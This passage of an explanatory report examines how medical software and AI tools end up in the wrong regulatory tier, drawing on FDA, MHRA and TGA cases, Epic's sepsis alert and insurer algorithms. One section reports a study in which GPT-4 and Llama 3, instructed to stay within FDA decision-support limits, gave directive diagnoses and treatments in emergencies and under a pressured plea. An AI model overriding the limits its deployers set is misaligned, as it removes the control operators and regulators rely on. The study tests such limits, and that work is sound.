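COCIR argues that makers "remain free to draft" a product's purpose as informing clinical management instead of driving it, however regulators define the two terms. It names no maker that has done this, and it has a motive to make it sound easy, since it wants legislators to use professional oversight instead of that distinction. Makers have also had little to gain from such wording under the current EU rule.

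In the United States, SeniorLife Technologies sold an app that assessed older people's walking and thinking. Its website used a softer term than "diagnosis", saying that caregivers could use the app for "a quick pre-diagnosis". One test used an iPad to follow a person's gaze for five minutes and look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. In a warning letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), the FDA treated this as diagnosis and told the company that it needed to make a submission before selling the app.

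Despite the prefix "pre-", the output concerned a particular disease in a particular person. The website also said that the app's models "recommend therapies". A reviewer can check what a tool's output contains rather than rely on how the tool is described, as Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does in its rules for note-taking software. The TGA says that displaying reference information is not a medical function, but applying that information to one patient to suggest a diagnosis or treatment is. By that test, the nurse could not call the dose calculator a reference tool, because it takes the patient's weight and returns a dose.

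### The wellness label

Owlet, an American company, sold a sock that measures a baby's pulse and blood oxygen during sleep. From 2016 the FDA told Owlet that the sock was a medical device and did not fall under the policy for low-risk wellness products. Five years later the sock was still on sale without authorisation. FDA's *Owlet Baby Care, Inc* (2021) quotes an Amazon listing which promised that the sock would "immediately notify you that your baby needs your attention" if readings left preset "safe" zones.

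The alarm was the clearest sign, because a parent woken by one at three in the morning will not take it as a lifestyle tip and may well call an ambulance. The company had also chosen the preset zones as the default, so the alarm could not be blamed on unusual users.

Owlet (2021) replied that it had worked with the FDA to follow the agency's guidance, that outside studies had shown the sock to be safe, and that 94% of parents in a survey of 5,000 reported better sleep. These points support the product but do not address whether the sock was a device. Owlet soon stopped selling the line, Kindelan reported that November in *Owlet stops selling baby-monitoring smart socks after FDA warning* (2021). The FDA closed the case in *Owlet Baby Care, Inc* (2024), writing that the company appeared to have fixed the violations.

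The dispute with WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, was less one-sided. After one calibration with an ordinary cuff, its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. FDA argued in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025) that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker calls it.

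The agency also pointed to how WHOOP presented the feature. The website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and a gauge in green, yellow and orange showed users a target range. WHOOP had added disclaimers, but the FDA had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

WHOOP replied that the feature is meant to help people understand how their bodies respond to daily life, "not to diagnose or treat any condition", according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and validated the results against clinical readings. It had also met FDA officials twice before the letter and explained in writing why it thought the law's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software applied. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025)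 reported that WHOOP would not disable the feature. Some specialists sympathised with the company, and Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive.

The FDA's wellness policy of January 2026 then allowed such estimates under certain conditions. In June the agency ended the dispute with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), saying it would not enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". The FDA based this decision on both the new policy and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and limited it to the modified version.

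The FDA now agrees with WHOOP's main point, that not every blood pressure estimate is medical. But calling a product "medical grade" still disqualifies it from the wellness policy, as National Law Review notes, so WHOOP's 2025 marketing would have failed the looser rules too.

### Self-declared low class

Babylon Health, a British company, offered a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and advised them what to do. Its website, now under the name eMed, said that the triage part of its AI service was "registered as a class 1 device" with the MHRA. Makers certify class I devices themselves, so the registration showed only that Babylon had put its own product in the lowest class, though a patient could easily have taken it for official approval.

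David Watkins, a consultant oncologist, spent several years recording videos of what he considered dangerous flaws in Babylon's chatbot. His allegations included errors in diagnosing heart attacks, according to Lintern (2021), *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*. After meeting him in October 2020, the MHRA wrote to him that it also had concerns and was exploring how to address them (Patient Safety Learning, *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*). Babylon said it met and exceeded legal standards and managed clinical risk at every stage of a product's life.

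None of this shows that Babylon broke the rules, because the rules were lenient. MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* puts these products in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them to class IIa. Software is unlikely to be a device if it lists every matching condition in alphabetical order, or if it only tells people where to seek care, such as a GP or an emergency department. Yet telling someone with a heart attack to book a GP appointment could kill them, even if the software never names a disease. *UK's MHRA says it has 'concerns' about Babylon Health* (Lomas, 2021) reported that the regulator itself had flagged a legal gap around triage chatbots.

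A reviewer who suspects that a builder has put a tool in too low a class can test it roughly as Watkins did, by describing invented patients with known emergencies and recording the tool's advice. A dozen cases would take perhaps an hour. That is too few to establish an error rate, but if the tool sends home even one patient with crushing chest pain, that is enough to show it doesn't belong in the lowest class.

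General chatbots now pose the same problem, and they have no declared class. In a TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) cites a test in which a health chatbot told people to stay at home or book a routine appointment in 51.6% of the cases that needed immediate hospital care. The TGA has begun planning a review of such products and wants suppliers to either remove the medical functions or register them.

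### Exempt device types

In the United States, a maker can avoid review before sale by classifying its product as an exempt type of device. One such type is exercise equipment that measures a patient's movements during rehabilitation. Exer Labs classified Exer Scan, which uses AI to analyse movement, as this type.

The company's website, however, invited doctors to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of the muscles, bones and joints) and offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. FDA concluded in *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) that these uses went beyond the exemption and asked the company to stop selling the product for them. During an inspection the previous October, FDA staff had also found that the company had no established procedures for controlling the product's design or handling complaints.

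Exer Labs responded to the inspection with new procedures and a plan for the rest. The FDA judged parts of the response inadequate and could not yet assess others. Its letter mentions no argument from the company that the exemption applied.

SeniorLife had registered its app under the same exercise equipment type. Two cases within seven months suggest that a popular exemption is a good place to look for misplaced products, although two letters are too few to show how common the problem is. Anyone could have found both mismatches in five minutes by comparing the companies' home pages with the one-sentence definition of the exempt type, but nobody at the FDA has to make that comparison before a product registered under an exempt type goes on sale.

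A hospital that lists tool types and the review each one needs will face the same risk. If unit converters need no review, someone will eventually submit a tool that calculates a child's morphine dose from the child's weight and call it a unit converter.

### Administrative tools

AI scribes have caused the widest dispute, partly because regulators have changed their positions. In a 2025 letter, NHS England wrote that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least class I status. It also complained that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", some of them as free trials, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. The paper *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* then identified 118 products marketed as AI scribes. Only nine claimed class I status, and the researchers could confirm that six of those were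 on the MHRA's register.

Many of the 109 suppliers that had claimed no device status may have been right, depending on what else their products did, although at the time this looked like large-scale evasion. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July 2026, does not count a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. It also treats drafting letters and suggesting codes for conditions that someone mentioned aloud as administrative. NHS England announced the new position in a joint letter with the MHRA the same day.

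Under the guidance, a scribe becomes a device if its maker intends it to add new information, such as a suggested diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention, or to order tests by itself. Marketing alone can make it a device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises conversations is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

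The TGA uses nearly the same examples but has gone further in checking real products. In its 2025 review of medical software, it said that scribes frequently offered diagnoses and treatment options and that suppliers were potentially breaking the law, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*. The vendors mostly welcomed clearer guidance, provided it did not stifle innovation. After a year of discussions with them, TGA official Tracey Duffy announced a move to compliance action, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). She said the review had found "scope creep" and AI influencing clinicians' decisions.

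In *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, Yesil (2026) reports that the TGA evaluated 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. No supplier had registered its product as one. Twelve products may not represent the whole market, and Australia exempts some decision support software from registration. However, suppliers must notify the TGA to use that exemption, and the TGA plans a systematic review of the products they report as exempt.

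A reviewer can check whether an AI scribe goes beyond its labelled purpose by comparing its note with the transcript. Any diagnosis, test or treatment that appears only in the note came from the software. The reviewer should repeat this check after updates, since both regulators expect makers to reassess a product whenever they add a feature.

This comparison is better at catching additions than omissions. If a patient mentions chest tightness and the scribe leaves it out of the summary, the next doctor to read the note may miss a heart problem. Every summary requires some judgement about what matters. The TGA partly recognises this by requiring that an administrative scribe not decide which parts of a patient's record are relevant, but it is hard to see how software could summarise a long record without making that decision.

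### Disclaimers that contradict the product

Vendors of the Australian scribes relied on standard disclaimers, according to Yesil. The TGA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the manufacturer makes medical claims or the product has features consistent with a medical device. The MHRA also rejects general disclaimers if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations.

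One of the MHRA's invented examples shows how the contradiction can arise. A maker says its scribe only summarises conversations, but users can click to add "generated insights", which include possible diagnoses. The maker warns beside the insights that the feature is "not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment", yet sales staff promote them. The MHRA treats the scribe as a medical device because the maker built and advertised a diagnostic feature.

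The simplest test is to try whatever the disclaimer rules out. If the product does it readily, the disclaimer mainly shows that the maker foresaw the use and chose not to prevent it. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and asks makers to change the design first. For a dose calculator on a ward, an "adults only" notice would be a warning, while blocking the calculation for a 12-kilogram patient would be a design change. In experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice despite warnings, which also supports changing the design.

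With generative AI, it is harder to say when a maker has done enough. A language model may offer a diagnosis because a user asked for one, even if the maker never built that feature. The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, but it still expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, says the exact consequences of this for scribes are unclear.

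### Evasion or honest disagreement

An unclear rule can explain why a maker puts its product in the wrong tier, but not why it describes the product one way to the regulator and another way to customers. Exer Labs relied on an exemption for exercise equipment while advertising a diagnostic product, which is stronger evidence of evasion than the wrong device type alone. It is still not proof, since in a small company the person who writes the website may never have read the exemption. SeniorLife's case looks worse because its app store pages displayed the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", which the agency called false and which confusion about exercise equipment can't explain.

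What the maker knew also matters. Owlet had heard the FDA's view for five years. WHOOP knew it too and kept selling, but it did so openly and gave legal reasons, and the FDA abandoned the broadest part of its argument. WHOOP's case looks like an honest disagreement about the law, combined with marketing that went too far. Babylon chose a class that the British rules seemed to allow.

Some scribe makers are probably confused about the rules, and others are probably avoiding them. In the TGA's consultation, 78% of respondents called the AI information on its website inadequate, and developers did not recognise themselves in the law's definitions, according to Harradine. Several scribe developers approached the regulator themselves. But RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from Australia's college of general practitioners, quotes the TGA's report on a "failure to engage with existing regulatory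 requirements". A supplier that still offers unregistered diagnoses after a year of discussions can less plausibly claim to be confused.

A regulator may need to judge motive before it imposes a penalty, but a hospital can move the tool to the tier its actual use requires without doing so, and then ask the builder how the description came about. Most staff who have built a tool with an agent will have made an honest mistake or never written a description. Punishing them for the first mismatch would teach others to hide their tools. If a builder repeats a misleading description after someone has explained the problem, the hospital has good reason to check that person's other tools.

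### A checklist of signs

A reviewer should write down the tool's stated purpose in one sentence and compare it with four things.

| Compare the purpose with | Signs that the tool belongs in a higher tier | Where the sign appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | It names a disease, or uses words such as "diagnose", "detect", "predict" or "medical-grade" | Exer Labs, SeniorLife, WHOOP |
| Default settings | Alarms, coloured target ranges, suggested diagnoses, or actions that need nobody's approval | Owlet, WHOOP, the MHRA's example scribes |
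| Usage logs | Patients, users or requests that the stated purpose does not cover | WHOOP users with hypertension |
| What users do next | They give a drug, order a test or decide against seeking care, with no other source | Concerns about Babylon and general chatbots |

An agent-built tool rarely has marketing, but the request the builder typed, the page's title and the message that came with the link are equivalent evidence. If the nurse's description reads "converts weights" and the message to a colleague reads "use this for paracetamol doses", the reviewer should believe the message. Reviewers should be somewhat cautious about relying on single words. AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a law firm's article, warns that "detect", "predict" and "screen" can quickly change how the FDA sees a product, but a tool that predicts how many beds a ward will need does not diagnose patients.

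The reviewer should check the default settings by opening the tool as a new user would and changing nothing. A diagnostic feature that is one click away counts as part of the tool, as it does for the MHRA. The reviewer should also check whether the tool saves or sends its output before anyone has approved it.

Reviewers can use logs to find a change of use that nobody has reported. The calculator would need to record only the weights that staff entered, without names. A run of 12-kilogram entries would show that staff were using a tool built for adults to calculate doses for children. One odd entry may be a typing error, so the reviewer should look for a pattern before moving the tool above the line, but should ask at once about any entry that could have led to a dangerous dose.

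The last comparison requires watching people work, because a tool's performance alone can be a poor predictor of how well people perform with it. Harradine cites a study in which language models alone identified the relevant conditions in 95% of cases, but people using the models did so in less than 35%. An hour on the ward would show whether nurses look up the dose elsewhere or draw up what the calculator displays.

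These signs come mostly from makers whom regulators caught, often through their own advertising. A more careful maker would correct its website before regulators looked and keep every description consistent. Usage logs and observation should therefore count for more than anything the builder has written. If they show nurses giving children doses straight from the screen, the calculator needs the review for that use, even if the builder always describes it as "reference only".

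## Finding harm that the tiers missed

Usage logs and observation show when a tool's description is wrong. They are less useful when the description is accurate, or when the rules don't cover what makes the tool dangerous. The EU's over-classification put low-risk software under heavy review, but risky software has also gone without review because its tier, or its lack of one, didn't account for something important. In most of these cases the maker had no need to evade device rules.

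### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

Epic could sell the alert without disguising anything. The exclusion for decision support was already law, and before September 2022 the FDA had published only drafts of its interpretation. The alert would have ranked high on IMDRF's grid, in category III, because it identifies early signs of disease in a critical situation. But IMDRF's categories impose no duties, and no American rule clearly required a review.

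Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model in 2021, using records from the University of Michigan's hospital. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), they examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients over ten months. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), so its sensitivity was 33%. It issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

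Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that even with only one alert per patient, clinicians would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one who developed sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients at every high score to find sepsis within the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109.

The study doesn't show how many patients the model harmed. About 60% of those it missed still received timely antibiotics, because doctors had noticed the infection themselves. Epic disputed the findings. Its results differed from the study's partly because Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, while the researchers used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection,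 so an alert that follows the order is of little help.

Epic responded with a second version that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In June 2022 the company said that hospitals using the update had seen more timely alerts and fewer false ones, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of that claim, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The study measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

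| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but false alarms remain common. Among 1,000 patients like Michigan's, about 41 would develop sepsis. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, the model would flag about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who would not develop sepsis. Repeated alerts make the false alarm problem worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, counted each prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

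The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely referral centres, where patients are often sicker and sepsis tends to begin later in the stay. It also can't predict sepsis reliably in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour with no count available, and the study left them out of its accuracy figures. All four sites had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

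TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a separate review by Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair objection to applying the figure to the second version, but many hospitals still use the first. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the critical study, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations, some of which may run several hospitals, still used the first.

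The FDA's January 2026 guidance lists software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm as a device. The agency has also authorised two competing sepsis tools, though neither decision covers Epic's model. In 2024 it granted the first authorisation for an AI sepsis tool to Prenosis, a Chicago company whose software combines 22 measurements into a risk score, as MedTech Dive reported. On 30 April 2026 it cleared a tool from Bayesian Health, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

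Most of a cleared tool's alerts can still be wrong. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports that 11.7% of the cleared tool's flags were correct, in a population where about 3% of patients had sepsis. The review added outside scrutiny of the errors. Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News (*How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA to test the model in varied hospitals, assess missed cases and alert fatigue, and plan for monitoring after sale.

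The tiers left out scale and local performance. IMDRF's category is based on what one wrong output could do to one patient, so it is the same whether the software is used in one hospital or 731. It also doesn't account for a product working better in some places than in others. An agent-built tool can fail in the same way on a smaller scale. If a second hospital copies the nurse's dose calculator but stocks the drug at a different strength, the calculator will give the wrong volume there, even if it was correct on the first ward.

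### Who paid for the alert

The company Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and earned part of its revenue from drug companies. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from an opioid maker in exchange for using the software to influence prescribing.

According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), the opioid maker paid nearly $1 million for an alert that encouraged doctors to assess a patient's pain. If the doctor entered a pain score above a certain level, the software offered a menu of options that included "Opioid Therapy". Prosecutors alleged that the drug company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and that the alert did not follow accepted guidelines on opioid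 prescribing. Practice Fusion had told the company that the alerts would increase its sales. The civil complaint alleged similar arrangements with thirteen other drug companies.

The company could commit this crime without misstating the software's device class. The alert looks much like decision support that American law excludes from device regulation. It used a number that a doctor typed in and offered a list of options instead of a single instruction. The doctor could easily see that a high pain score had triggered the alert, but not why opioids were on the list.

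The FDA's current guidance might catch such an alert, because it calls for recommendations to be based on well-understood and accepted sources. But the maker decides for itself whether its software meets that test, and a maker that takes money for an alert has a financial reason to decide that it does. The guidance also does not recommend disclosing the content's funders to users, and it explicitly does not address the labelling of decision support that drug companies distribute.

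The US government paid doctors to adopt certified record systems, and Practice Fusion's software was certified. Most of the settlement, $118.6 million, resolved allegations that the company had obtained the certification with false statements. The alleged faults were technical, such as a disabled export function, so certification offered little protection against a biased menu. Prosecutors pursued the payments under the law against kickbacks, after doctors had already used the alerts.

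The tiers did not account for who paid for the content. Announcing the settlement, a senior official said the government expects "honesty and candor" from vendors who claim to provide unbiased medical information (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, 2020). A reviewer can ask for the source of each recommendation and compare the menu with a guideline that the sponsor did not write.

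Commercial influence could enter an agent-built tool without any payment to the builder. An agent asked to make a pain-management tool might take its treatment options from a web page that a drug company wrote. The nurse who requested the tool would have no conflict of interest and would not know where the options came from, so it would help if the agent recorded its sources as it worked.

### Algorithms for ending care

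An insurer's software can affect patients' health without diagnosing or treating anyone. In 2020 the American insurer UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool projects how long patients will need care after they leave hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. If an insurer stops paying on the projected day, a patient who still can't walk safely may have to go home or pay privately.

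In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's insurance for older people. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies breached the patients' insurance agreements by using nH Predict to deny care, and that the tool overrode decisions by the patients' doctors.

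The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that the lawsuit "has no merit" and that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. According to the spokesperson, the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need, while coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

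The court has not decided who is right. A judge allowed the case to continue and refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into two stages. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts in support of treating the case as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on regulators' approval of its insurance rates. The plaintiffs argue that the company could have raised it months earlier (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion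 to Amend*, 2026).

Even if the company's description is accurate, the tool may have had a large influence. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. Employees with such a target could make every decision themselves and still have little freedom to disagree with the tool. This allegation has yet to be tested in court, but it shows why a reviewer should ask how managers judge the people who check a tool's output.

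Device law barely applies here, because a tool that projects the length of a stay for an insurer has no medical purpose in the legal sense. It therefore doesn't qualify as a device, and the seriousness of the patient's condition is never considered. The American exclusion for software that helps run a health facility may not cover an insurer's tool, but the tool doesn't need an exclusion because it was never a device.

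Here the tiers lacked a way to count serious effects on a person when the software's purpose is not medical. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it lists uses such as hiring, rather than relying on whether a product is medical. Hospitals face the same problem with tools they call administrative. An agent-built page that predicts how many beds a ward will need tomorrow can do little direct harm to a patient. But if someone adds a column that ranks current patients by how soon they could leave, a wrong ranking could lead staff to send a sick person home, even though the tool still diagnoses nobody.

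### Language models told to stay below the line

A general language model has no single medical purpose that could place it in a tier. Its maker may say it is not for clinical decisions, and a hospital may instruct it to give only support that needs no device review. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether such an instruction works. They reported their results in a preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), and then in a journal article, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025).

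According to the preprint, the researchers used versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 from May 2024. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore follow two rules drawn from the agency's guidance. It could support a health professional's decision but not replace or direct the professional's judgement. They specifically warned it against giving a diagnosis or treatment directive in an urgent case.

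Each model then received three requests in a row. The first was a question about preventive care, the second was about an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose, and the third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran this sequence five times in each of five medical settings, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

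Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care, although Llama 3 sometimes briefly displayed a forbidden answer before replacing it with a refusal. In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules in all 25 answers and Llama 3 did so in 52%. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke them in 80% of answers and Llama 3 in 36%. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained clinicians.

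Advice that broke the rules could still be good. A model that refused to mention naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, might let someone die. The researchers judged all of the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own list of examples, in which Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an opioid overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is a bleed. The list may contain a copying error, but if it doesn't, the researchers were too lenient.

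No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. These may follow such instructions more reliably, or they may be more willing to help in an emergency, and we can't tell which from the 2024 percentages. The journal article's abstract is also more cautious than the preprint's. It no longer describes the output as a violation of the FDA's requirements, and it calls for regulation if hospitals or companies formally deploy such models for clinical use.

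Formal deployment may not be the main concern, since the public increasingly relies on general models for health decisions, although their makers say not to (*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, already includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated medical device, and that the FDA should be required to intervene.

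The tiers do not account for tools whose behaviour can go beyond their stated purpose. The FDA can treat a program that predicts heart attacks within 24 hours differently from one that predicts long-term risk, because each program makes only one kind of prediction. A chatbot user can ask a routine question and then describe an emergency in the next message. Weissman and colleagues conclude that instructions alone do not constrain a chatbot's output enough, and suggest either new ways to constrain it or a kind of authorisation that does not depend on one specific use.

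The nurse's calculator does not have this problem as long as it runs as ordinary code, because it can return only a dose. If an agent adds a chat box so that staff can "ask about the result", the tool could answer questions about any drug or patient. A reviewer would learn more from testing the chat box with 25 awkward requests, some of them urgent, than from reading the instructions meant to limit it.

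### Devices that passed review and still failed

Putting a tool in the right tier helps only if the review can find the fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. They attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

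Of the 182 events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research found for all devices cleared through the same route. That route relies on equivalence to an existing device and usually doesn't require the maker to test the product prospectively on patients. After adjusting for several other factors, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. They suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

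The link with missing validation may be weaker than this suggests, because Lee and colleagues could see only the validation that makers had reported publicly. They also found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suspect that investors press these companies to launch quickly, but the companies may also sell more units and more complicated machines, which gives faults more chances to appear. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a careful company may recall a product before it hurts anyone.

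A later study had a similar sample and a less certain result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw figures support the earlier finding, since makers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But recall rates also differed by type of product, at 2.1% for software sold alone and 12.1% for software built into equipment. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of recall over time was 39% higher for devices whose records did not say whether a study existed. The plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

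Together the two studies give moderate support to the idea that review without clinical testing lets faults through, but they can't show how many recalls such testing would have prevented. Of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, only three had been tested for whether patients fared better, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The paper adds that a new device can claim equivalence to an older one that itself had little clinical evidence, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

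The problem in these cases was a lack of testing with the people who would use the device, rather than the tier. Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the product, and they affected 12 devices. A pharmacist who reviews the ward's calculator by comparing its formula with that of an approved one could find the two identical and pass it. If the pharmacist watched nurses enter real weights, they might see someone type 26 for a child who weighs 26 pounds. The calculator expects kilograms, and the child weighs about 12 kilograms, so the dose it shows would be more than twice the right one.

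## Handling tools built and used inside one organisation

Each recalled device was sold by a company that could call it back. The hospital has never sold the ward's calculator, and most agent-built tools will never be sold either, so the closest precedents are the rules for tools that an organisation makes for its own staff. EU law has a set of such rules for hospitals, while US law has only fragments. American banks have worked under guidance on financial models since 2011, and they build many of those models themselves.

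### The EU's exemption for health institutions

Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a health institution can make a device for its own use without involving a notified body. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the institution must satisfy several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system, meaning set procedures for designing, testing and correcting it.
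- It justifies in its records that no equivalent product on the market meets the specific needs of its patients well enough.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the institution and the device, and explains any safety or performance requirement that the device does not fully meet.
- It documents the design, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for the authorities to check, and follows that documentation.
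- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.
- It tells the authorities on request how it uses the device and why it made it.

The exemption does not cover manufacturing on an industrial scale, and national governments can restrict particular types of device.

The justification may be the hardest condition for the nurse's calculator to meet. Companies already sell dose calculators, and being able to make one with an agent for almost nothing does not count as a patient need. The hospital would have to show, for example, that no commercial product handles a dosing protocol its patients require.

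The conditions are also the same for every risk class. If the eye clinic's injection calculator counts as a device, it needs the same kinds of record and declaration as a program that plans radiotherapy. That may be reasonable when a hospital's engineers build a few devices a year, but when a tool takes fifteen minutes to build, the paperwork would take far longer.

The ban on transfer depends on legal ownership, which has little to do with how dangerous a tool is. The calculator could spread from an adult ward to every children's ward in the hospital without leaving the legal entity. But if the nurse gave a copy to a separately owned clinic that used it for the same kind of patient, the exemption would no longer cover it. The other conditions help a little, since a hospital that had documented the calculator's purpose and reviewed its use should notice that it was being used for children.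 However, those conditions set no date for the review, and the calculator reached the whole ward in a day.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would loosen these rules, but it is not yet law. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In-Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the reform would remove some documentation duties and let health institutions transfer devices to one another if this serves patient safety or public health. For laboratory tests, which have their own regulation, the reform would also drop the condition that no equivalent product is on the market. The Commission wants to promote research on in-house devices and give patients access to them where no alternative exists.

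Allowing transfers makes sense, because other hospitals should be able to use a sound tool. But the receiving hospital would still need to test it, since its pharmacy may stock drugs at different strengths.

### Models that American hospitals build for themselves

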